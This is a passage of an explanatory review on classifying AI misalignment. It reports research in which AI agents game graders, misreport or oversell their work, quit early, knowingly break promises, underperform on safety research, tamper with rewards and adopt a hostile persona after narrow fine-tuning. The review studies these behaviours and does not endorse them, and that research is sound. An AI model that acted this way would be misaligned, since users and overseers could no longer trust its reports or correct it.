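Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent satisfies the grader 60% of the time when it attempts the hardest part of a task, 80% when it skips that part without saying so, and 30% when it skips the part and admits it. Training will then favour skipping the part silently. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a grader exists.

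Greenblatt thinks the result is mostly a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, with no single coherent goal of looking successful. For example, Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Training could produce this habit if runs that reached the limit were cut off and scored as failures. Models also favored narrow tests that were sure to pass instead of tests of a whole program, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low rewards.

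A commenter thought a simpler explanation was enough, namely that the models do whatever they can to get what training would reward. The models readily admit failure, which is evidence against a single goal of looking successful, because an agent with that goal would have reason to deny it. This is weaker evidence against a goal of getting reward, since graders may penalise a denial more than an omission.

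Greenblatt acknowledges that many of the examples may be partly capability problems. Given a hard task with complicated constraints, models often relaxed the constraints and solved an easier problem of no value. Greenblatt thinks they partly misunderstood the task and partly did not bother to check whether the easier version was useful. On Redwood Research's site, a reader asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it. Models that assessed their work badly but without bias would sometimes undersell it, so one-sided errors toward overstatement are some evidence of a trained tendency. But a model can also be overconfident without trying to impress. That may be true of the models that kept guessing on factual questions despite heavy penalties.

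*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the capability explanation for some failures. It describes agents that ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring ideas and how long their papers could be. Exceeding a page limit does not make work look more successful to the person who set the limit, so the agents probably failed to keep track of their instructions. They also responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. They may have done this to protect a good impression or because they could not think of anything better.

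Wei Dai, who had argued years earlier that calling a problem one of "competence" makes it look unimportant, commented that inability might be a more serious problem here than lack of effort. People notice when an agent does not try, but they may not notice when it tries hard and produces wrong work that looks right to everyone, including the agent.

### Marks's reply

Marks praised the post and said that it had shown the behaviour to be more common than Marks had thought. But Marks put "misaligned" in quotation marks, because many traditional notions of misalignment would not have covered an agent that makes only a superficial effort on work that is hard to evaluate. Those notions were mostly about systems that work against people. Marks listed several kinds of behaviour that had seemed plausible a few years earlier for models as capable as today's, and said that current models do not:

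- "training-game", which means working out how the training process operates and acting so as to get high reward from it
- pursue malign goals, such as gaining power, consistently across many situations
- scheme, which means strategically undermining their training, safety tests or other oversight
- take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes
- try to influence the world beyond the task they have been given, for instance by steering money to causes they like.

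Marks distinguishes learned habits from the active pursuit of a goal. An agent with a habit of writing rosy reports does not look for new ways to deceive when someone blocks the old one. The habit is therefore easier to detect and measure, and it is less likely to do harm beyond making the agent less useful for certain tasks.

Marks also objected that some people treat sycophancy or the strange behaviour of early chatbots as bad news about alignment, but do not treat the absence of scheming as good news. This is inconsistent, because if seeing a behaviour would make a theory more likely, looking for it properly and not finding it must make the theory at least slightly less likely.

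The size of this drop depends on how strongly the theory predicted scheming in current models. Suppose someone thinks that if training tends to produce schemers, there is a 50% chance that current models would already show it. Seeing no scheming halves the odds that training has this tendency. If they expected only a 4% chance, the odds fall by just 4%. Marks lowered the estimated chance of coherent training-gaming in models at a certain future level of coding ability from perhaps 15% to about 5%.

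One commenter doubted that the absence of long-term goals was reassuring, because developers had mostly trained the models on short, self-contained tasks. If long-term goals come from training on long tasks, nobody should have expected them yet. This objection weakens the evidence on long-term goals, but not the evidence on training-gaming, which can increase a model's reward within a single short task.

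Marks is right about older notions that require a rival goal, but other early work covered this behaviour, including the Codex paper's capability test. Greenblatt also cites earlier scenarios by Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano in which training leads AI systems to produce results that look good to people instead of results that are good. However, the systems in those scenarios eventually take over, which is more dangerous than leaving a refactoring unfinished.

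Marks did not regard the behaviour as harmless or rule out the more frightening kinds in future models. Marks also did not think current models were aligned enough to take over alignment research.

### Greenblatt's answer and later evidence

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that current models do not scheme, pursue malign goals across situations or try to influence the world beyond their tasks. But Greenblatt had put the chance of scheming in models of roughly this ability at about 2%, and so thought its absence should change people's minds only a little. However, companies had released models that often cheated, which Greenblatt had assumed they would be able to prevent.

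They differed most over training-gaming. Greenblatt believed some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly hard and fairly consistently about what their graders would reward, though not always skilfully. Greenblatt had also seen models make their mistakes less visible, perhaps partly on purpose, but had not seen a serious attempt to hide one. Marks conceded that early versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had in rare cases actively concealed mistakes. Marks found this frightening but believed the final version no longer did this.

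Later evidence on the absent kinds is mixed. Anthropic reviewed incidents in which Claude took harmful actions while following instructions to conduct a cyberattack, and found that it never tried to conceal its actions. But *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a finding that an OpenAI model did worse than it could on safety research without revealing this. If the model underperforms only on safety research, a general habit of seeking apparent success would not explain it. However, safety research is also unusually hard to check, and Greenblatt found that models made the least effort on hard-to-check work.

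### Do models learn to please their graders?

An agent that writes rosy reports out of habit will keep writing them whatever it learns about its grader, but one that wants to please the grader should change if it comes to believe that the grader prefers frank reports. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test OpenAI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

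Their method has four steps:

1. They use a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader wants one thing and another party wants the opposite. For instance, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbs the claims as background knowledge.
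3. They fine-tune another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

If *f* is a feature such as single quotation marks, *G* is the grader, *D* is the other party and *R* is the share of outputs with the feature, the measure is

gap = *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*)

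If the first copy uses single quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two parties' preferences must conflict because, in early trials where they didn't, models that learned what one party wanted inferred that other parties wanted the same. A model might then have adopted the grader's style to please users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot imitate an example.

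Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (copies saved at different points) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

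They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

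The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that it had previously assumed the grader rewarded completion. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, but reasoned that the grader only runs tests. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it.

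Training a model to cheat can also make it more responsive to graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, point out that a model could cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. They tested this with two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks where altering the tests earned reward. The average gap in the grader's favour, measured on a harmless point of coding style, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than a habit of altering them.

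The method has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues checked it on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. But on three of four tests, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the checkpoints had not had the safety training given to released models. The results support Greenblatt's suspicion about some OpenAI models and show that training can produce something more like a goal than a set of habits, but they do not show that this is why Claude oversold a refactoring. For Claude, the paper cites Anthropic's findings about other versions of the model. Early snapshots of Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. After gaining access to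 the answers, a Mythos model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". In Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour.

### Overstated research

In another study, models inflated their results while their reasoning was being recorded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, and Fable's achieved none.

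Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. For example, if a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear how little the methods did, and barely credited the earlier work behind them.

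As in the refactoring, little of this was directly untrue. Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure), but they leave open whether the models cheated intentionally, were confused or behaved incoherently. Fable's remark makes confusion about the purpose of the runs unlikely, but it does not explain why the write-up contains so little about them. The model may have wanted to hide the weakness, or it may habitually write papers that emphasise success, as many published papers do.

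### Greenblatt's forecasts so far

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

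The year runs until April 2027, but the early evidence fits that distinction. A commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released days after the post, was better about finishing its work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark where the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. It sometimes said that its solution used different numbers from those in its code.

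Overselling also continued in Epoch AI's experiment. GPT-6 Astra already knew of the published method and based its own on it, but didn't mention it. Fable 5.1 presented a change that had contributed little as its main innovation.

Lower rates of cheating may partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. When peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. New models also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. Cheating and unfinished work could plausibly become much rarer by April 2027, but nothing yet suggests that overselling has almost disappeared.

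### What the definitions say about overstated work

The unfinished refactoring and the misleading report are both misalignment under the behavioural definition, since the user wanted neither. Greenblatt's title is easiest to defend under this definition. Studies that rely on users' complaints would miss many misleading reports, just as they miss much flattery.

The motivational definition is easier to apply to o3 than to Opus 4.5. The late o3 checkpoint that knowingly chose the grader's preference over the leadership's was misaligned whether or not misalignment requires a rival aim. Opus 4.5 might be like a human assistant who habitually describes their work too favourably but is still trying to help. That becomes harder to believe if the habit continues after clear instructions to stop. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 such instructions about quitting early, and it often ignored them. If its behaviour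 comes from many separate habits with no aim behind them, it is misaligned only if alignment requires trying to do what the user wants.

On the interpretive definition, "it wants to look successful" predicts that agents will skip the parts that are hard to check, avoid tests that might fail and leave problems out of their reports. It does not predict that they will admit everything when asked. "It wants the grader's approval" does better for the late o3 checkpoint, because it also predicts how the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs. Dung could count both as wrong goals, with more confidence about o3.

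The capability test gives different results for the work and the report. Nobody showed that Opus 4.5 could complete the refactoring, so the test is inconclusive about its failure to finish. The model could write that the job was unfinished, since it did so when asked, and it could surely tell that the user would want to know. The report is therefore misalignment, unless the model noticed the gap only because of the question. Marks's example of superficial effort is also misalignment wherever someone can get better work from the same model.

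Under the short version of the knowledge-based definition, Fable 5's repeated runs are a stronger case of misalignment than the refactoring because their purpose appears in the model's reasoning, though the harm was slight. Under the full version, any harm that results from a reward for looking successful is misalignment, even if the agent never noticed that its report was misleading. This is because the reward is part of the system's training and no designer would endorse it as a reason for the harm.

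## Whether training one failure into a model brings the others

Flattery, invented birthdays and an agent's overselling of its work may have a common cause inside the model, one that also produces hostile or deceptive behaviour. If so, there is a basis for calling them all misalignment, and a developer who finds one has reason to look for the others. If all they share is that nobody wanted them, the label would hide the differences between them. Researchers have tested for a common cause by training a single bad habit into a model and measuring what else changes.

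### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary programming help. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour elsewhere.

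Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause this. Betley and colleagues trained other models on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and found no wider misbehaviour in their tests. In these conversations the assistant does what it was asked, whereas in the original ones it harms an unsuspecting user, so the models may have learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code.

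Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a mistake alone did not count. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on the correct answers did not behave like this.

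The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned on unrelated questions when a grader rewarded it for inaccurate answers during reinforcement learning. A score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

These experiments show that wrong answers and hostile ones can have a common cause. They are weaker evidence about deployed models, because no developer deliberately trains a product only on thousands of wrong answers.

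### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Real training data mixes good examples with a few bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when up to 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when a system prompt told the models to write their answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in training, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code.

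In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were seafood recipes containing something poisonous, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, and still found misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code training. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples also misbehaved when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

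This makes emergent misalignment more relevant to deployed models, since a small share of bad data might do harm that ordinary tests miss. But the bad data in these experiments was unusually uniform. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. They saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

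### A "toxic persona" in the model's activity

To find out whether different bad habits have the same cause, researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity. If *h* is the list of numbers that describes this activity at one layer, a direction is another list, *v*, of the same length. Adding a multiple of it gives

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength of the push. Researchers call this steering. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait. The term comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and co-authors, who studied "evil", sycophancy and hallucination as traits of this kind.

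Wang and colleagues searched for directions that could explain emergent misalignment:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity down into a large number of features, each with its own direction.
2. They measured how strongly each of 2.1 million features was active in GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice.
3. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the model with each.
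4. They kept the ten that best controlled misalignment, and looked at the texts that activated them.

The most powerful feature represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed their misalignment. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than probing can provide. The feature was also active in every emergently misaligned model examined, whether it was trained on code, health or cars.

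But this is a shared cause of malicious and unethical replies. Wang and colleagues' measure left out flattery and honest error, so the result does not show that the toxic persona leads a chatbot to praise a bad poem.

### Training on flattery, invented facts and wrong sums

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by starting with the ordinary failures. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. Six datasets came from *Persona Vectors* and covered evil replies, sycophancy, hallucination, wrong mathematics, bad medical advice and slanted opinions. The other seven contained insecure code or wrong advice. For 12 of the 13, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers.

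They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subjects it had been trained on. If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The shift is the increase in a model's failure rate after training, divided by the largest increase that was possible. For example, a model whose hallucination rate rises from 20% to 40% has a shift of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The table shows the average shifts.

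| Behaviour | Shift after bad answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Hostility to human control | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Abuse | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Help with dangerous requests | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Fine-tuning itself did not cause the deterioration, since the controls either hardly changed or improved. Loss of ability explains little of it, because the badly trained models lost only about 1.5 percentage points more than the controls on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

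Training on sycophancy shifted other behaviours by an average of 0.33, and training on hallucination shifted them by 0.31. These averages cover deception, discrimination, hostility to human control, abuse and help with dangerous requests. Teaching a model to flatter or invent facts can therefore make it hostile. The experiment does not show whether training on sycophancy causes hallucination, or the reverse, because the training examples covered so many subjects that fewer than 30 of the 400 relevant test questions remained. The averages exclude these results.

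By contrast, models trained on ordinary mistakes, in this case wrong mathematics, gave no misaligned answers to the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but their deception score shifted by 0.31. That shift is less certain than it looks. The original models already answered the deception questions, which came from the MASK benchmark, deceptively 40% to 70% of the time. The two AI judges that scored the replies also agreed only moderately with a human on what counted as deception (0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

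The bad training increased some forms of sycophancy but not others. Models became more likely to match a user's politics (a shift of 0.25) and to accept a wrong answer that the user suggested (0.13), but their tendency to abandon a right answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" barely changed (0.005). A model that gives way when questioned about whether 91 is prime is showing this last form of sycophancy.

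There are signs that inconsistency also increases, although it was not one of the eight behaviours. Every model gave fewer coherent replies after bad training, but one barely changed. This fits the inconsistency that Graham and colleagues found in similarly trained models.

### One cause or one dose?

Domingues and colleagues also asked how many independent patterns there were among the eight shifts. They looked for the combination of behaviours that accounted for the most variation, then for the one that accounted for most of the rest, and so on. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of variation that these patterns explain, the effective number of patterns is

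1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₈²)

The effective number is 8 if the behaviours vary independently and 1 if they always move together. It was 1.63. The first pattern explained 77.5% of the variation, the second 9.8% and the third 4.1%. All eight behaviours contributed to the first pattern in the same direction, and deception dominated the second.

This is weaker evidence for a single underlying tendency than it appears, because some models may simply absorb more from the same training. The calculation first subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation consists of differences between the eight models. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on nearly everything, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. If models differ in how much they absorb, their scores will rise together even if each behaviour has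 its own cause, just as pupils who study longer may do better in both French and chemistry.

Gemma-4-31B is an exception to the common pattern. Its deception shifted by 0.43, but nothing else shifted by more than 0.07, so deception can rise with little change in anything else.

### Forecasting which failures will appear

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the side effects of training from the data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 small datasets, though not in every combination, and tested for 16 failures, including sycophancy, hallucination, deception and power-seeking. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having appeared if the model chose that option significantly more often after training and the increase exceeded the drift that harmless training normally caused in the same model.

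Datasets that produced one failure usually produced many. An AI auditor read each dataset, and another model used its report to score how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. A dataset's highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after training. Forecasts of a particular failure were no worse when they kept the highest score but left out the score for that failure. How bad a dataset was overall seemed to matter more than which failure it contained.

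That conclusion depends on the AI reader being able to tell failures apart. Its scores for particular failures had a correlation of 0.97 with the highest score, so it may only have detected that the data was bad. The failures also had different base rates, and leaving these out made the forecasts worse than leaving out any other information did. With the base rates included, about 80% of the time the system gave a higher probability to a failure that appeared than to one that did not.

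In the forecaster's training set, about a quarter of the combinations of model, dataset and failure counted as failures that had appeared, so the failures often appeared without one another. Of the failures that appeared after training on something other than harmless data, about 15% increased by less than one percentage point. Choosing a bad option on a test is only indirect evidence of how a model will behave in conversation. The study is closer to normal development than most because some datasets mixed bad examples into real training data, but the researchers still added those examples on purpose.

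### From flattery to tampering with rewards

An older worry is that a model rewarded for flattery will move on to more serious ways of gaining reward. Carson Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They took models trained to be helpful but not harmless or honest, and gave them a series of tasks the models could exploit. The early tasks rewarded flattery. Later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, used only as a test, the model could edit the program that calculated its reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern in such experiments in which success at easy forms of cheating makes later forms more likely and sometimes leads to tampering with the reward, which the models were not trained to do.

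McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series on a small scale with gpt-4o-mini, which had been through ordinary safety training. They let the model attempt a task, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that scored well. This never led to reward tampering. They had to stop two of the three runs after the two flattery tasks because the model altered a checklist successfully too few times to provide enough training examples. When they showed the model its score and let it reflect and try again while they collected examples, tampering appeared in two of three runs, but very rarely.

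A model may not need training in flattery before it cheats in this way, because it can discover the cheating while trying to raise its score. Without any fine-tuning, gpt-4o-mini never altered the checklist in 10,000 single attempts at one of the harder tasks, but it did so in 2% of trials when it could see its score and reflect. Other models reached rates of up to 97%.

The series also makes it hard to isolate the effect of flattery. A model that reaches the final task has usually learned to falsify checklists too, which is much closer to tampering with a reward than flattery is. Cheating was also the only way to score well, so the training was far more one-sided than thumbs-up ratings from chatbot users. The experiments show that training that starts with flattery can lead to tampering under these conditions, but they are weak evidence that ordinary sycophantic models are heading toward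 it.

### Do the failures occur together without bad training?

Models that nobody trained to misbehave provide more relevant evidence, though there is less of it. *The Granularity Gap* scored Gemini models on sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse requests properly. Sycophancy correlated at 0.40 with untruthfulness and 0.36 with poor refusals. These failures tend to occur together, but a correlation of 0.40 means one score accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation may exist because the scores partly measure the same thing, since a reply that accepts a user's false premise is both sycophantic and untrue.

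The models were also much more sycophantic under some kinds of pressure than others, so a model that flatters users can still refuse to help with a crime. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average sycophancy was 3.27 when users wanted their egos flattered but 1.72 when users proposed something unethical.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that deliberately training models to be sycophantic need not cause wider harm. They fine-tuned models from two families on sycophantic answers, then tested them for false beliefs, harmful compliance, hostile answers and lying. Each measure of misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the shift of 0.33 that Domingues and colleagues report. The two groups used different models and measures, but the training data may matter most. Domingues and colleagues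 chose the most blatant available version of each dataset because it was the most likely to have wide effects. Blatant flattery may have wider effects than ordinary agreement because it suggests a bad character rather than a merely polite one.

Baek and colleagues also question whether researchers can tell sycophancy from scheming. Some models behave better when they believe someone is monitoring them, which many researchers read as a strategy for protecting hidden goals. When gpt-oss-20b processed replies of this kind, features related to being rated were more active in the monitored condition (0.07 against 0.04), while features related to getting caught barely differed (0.15 against 0.14). This could mean that such models are trying to please their evaluators. But the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, and Baek and colleagues do not rule out scheming.

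Sycophancy, too, may be more than one thing. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that saw only the text could identify the mode 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Some of that separation could reflect differences between the situations, but the modes also relied on different parts of the network. If sycophancy has several mechanisms, hallucination is unlikely to share all of them.

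Wang and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. These models are closer to the overselling agents Greenblatt described than to a model that recommends robbing a bank. So far, the case for a common mechanism is good for harmful advice and malice, moderate for cheating and deception, and poor for everyday flattery and invented facts such as birthdays.

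### A careless character or a malicious one?

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that training changes the character the model plays. A text predictor trained to produce thousands of harmful answers can do so by playing someone who would give them, and it then keeps playing that character when it answers other questions. This explanation fits the toxic persona feature and the different result for code written for teaching. Some models also described the change. After OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for insecure code, its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona" in one case, whereas the original model had often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

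But bad advice can come from carelessness or malice. A careless adviser would make mistakes about both law and cars, but would not normally propose a Ponzi scheme, so the models trained on bad advice look malicious. The models trained on wrong mathematics look more careless, since they gave no hostile answers to the open questions. However, their higher deception scores suggest that they also gave in more easily to pressure.

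The difference between a malicious character and a careless one matters most for the motivational definition. A malicious character is misaligned even if misalignment requires a rival aim, but a careless one may still be trying to help, unless it is so careless that it is not really trying. These judgments apply to the character, and a network may play several characters. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on recipes was harmless in a road-trip scenario and sometimes malicious in a fishing-trip scenario, so a single verdict on the whole model would be misleading.

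On the interpretive definition, malice is worth attributing to a model because it lets us predict the model's answers on subjects absent from the training. Dung could count it as a wrong goal. Attributing carelessness lets us predict errors but not what end the errors will serve, so carelessness is closer to what Frankish would call playing the chat game badly.

The capability test counts both characters as misaligned. The models were able to give good advice, since they did so before the bad training and largely did so again after a little harmless training. They could presumably still tell that a user with a faulty car wanted it repaired. The behavioural definition also counts both as misaligned if we judge by what users want. If we judge by what the researchers wanted, only the spread of wrong advice to other subjects could count, because they had trained the models to give wrong advice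 about cars.

Under the short version of the knowledge-based definition, a malicious character that knows its advice is harmful is misaligned, while a careless one is only mistaken. The full version counts both as misaligned in a commercial product, because no developer would accept either character as a good reason for harming a user.

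## How laboratories, researchers and governments classify these failures

AI companies and governments have to classify failures before anyone has settled what causes them. A company must decide which chapter of a safety report covers invented facts, and a regulator must decide which tendencies companies have to look for. As a result, the same failure can be labeled differently in different documents.

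### What Anthropic and OpenAI count as alignment

Both companies publish a system card, a report on how the model did in safety tests, with each major model. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic covers hallucination and sycophancy in the summary of its alignment assessment and describes both as "markedly improved". The same summary covers risky actions the model takes on its own initiative and its resistance to misuse.

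Anthropic had grouped these failures differently for Claude Opus 4.5. The abstract of that model's system card listed honesty alongside tests of safeguards and agentic safety, separately from an alignment assessment that included sycophancy. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview included honesty and hallucination in the alignment assessment, according to the online summary *Section 4a*. A change in a company's alignment results may therefore partly reflect a change in what it puts under that heading.

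OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for hallucinations and alignment. To measure hallucinations, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors and counted how often the new model made any error, whatever the cause. The alignment chapter is mostly about agents that get around restrictions or mislead users. But OpenAI also counts "overstating confidence" in coding work as mild misalignment, and an invented birthday likewise misleads because the model overstates its confidence.

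OpenAI and Anthropic use names that suggest different motives for much the same behaviour. One of OpenAI's alignment tests gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not admit that it could not search, and OpenAI discusses the failure under deception. Anthropic calls a similar failure hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, another online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes earlier Claude models that printed invented results from tools they did not have.

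OpenAI's severity scale for coding agents combines two of the definitions of misalignment, one based on behaviour and the other on motive. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI can therefore treat an action as serious without first proving that the model intended it. Level 4, the highest, requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level 4 flag so far has been a false alarm.

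### Ten "alignment failures"

Some researchers use a much broader label. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten "alignment failures". Hallucination and sycophancy are on the list, along with deception, power-seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty and two kinds of vulnerability to malicious prompts.

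This broad heading covers several narrower categories. Hallucination means making claims that a supplied source does not support. Concealing uncertainty means answering confidently instead of signalling ignorance. The botanist's invented birthday falls into this second category, although most other documents would call it a hallucination. Deception requires the model to state, under pressure, something it "privately knows to be false".

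Other researchers apply the broad label with less explanation. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) describes "evil, hallucinating, and sycophantic" as core misalignment traits, which it takes from *Persona Vectors*. Its method steers a model towards several traits at once, and the three traits did not always respond alike. In one experiment with a Mistral model, each extra unit of steering raised the hallucination score by 0.633 and the evil score by 0.083, but lowered the sycophancy score by 0.014. Because the steering directions can interfere with each other, this result doesn't prove that the traits are independent, but it doesn't support treating them as one either.

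### The official documents

European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will do so. It lists ten model propensities, or tendencies, that may be sources of risk. The first two are "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". A tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources is a separate item, and so is "lack of performance reliability". The list is explicitly incomplete and does not include sycophancy. A company could put sycophancy under misalignment with human intent or under the tendency to manipulate or deceive.

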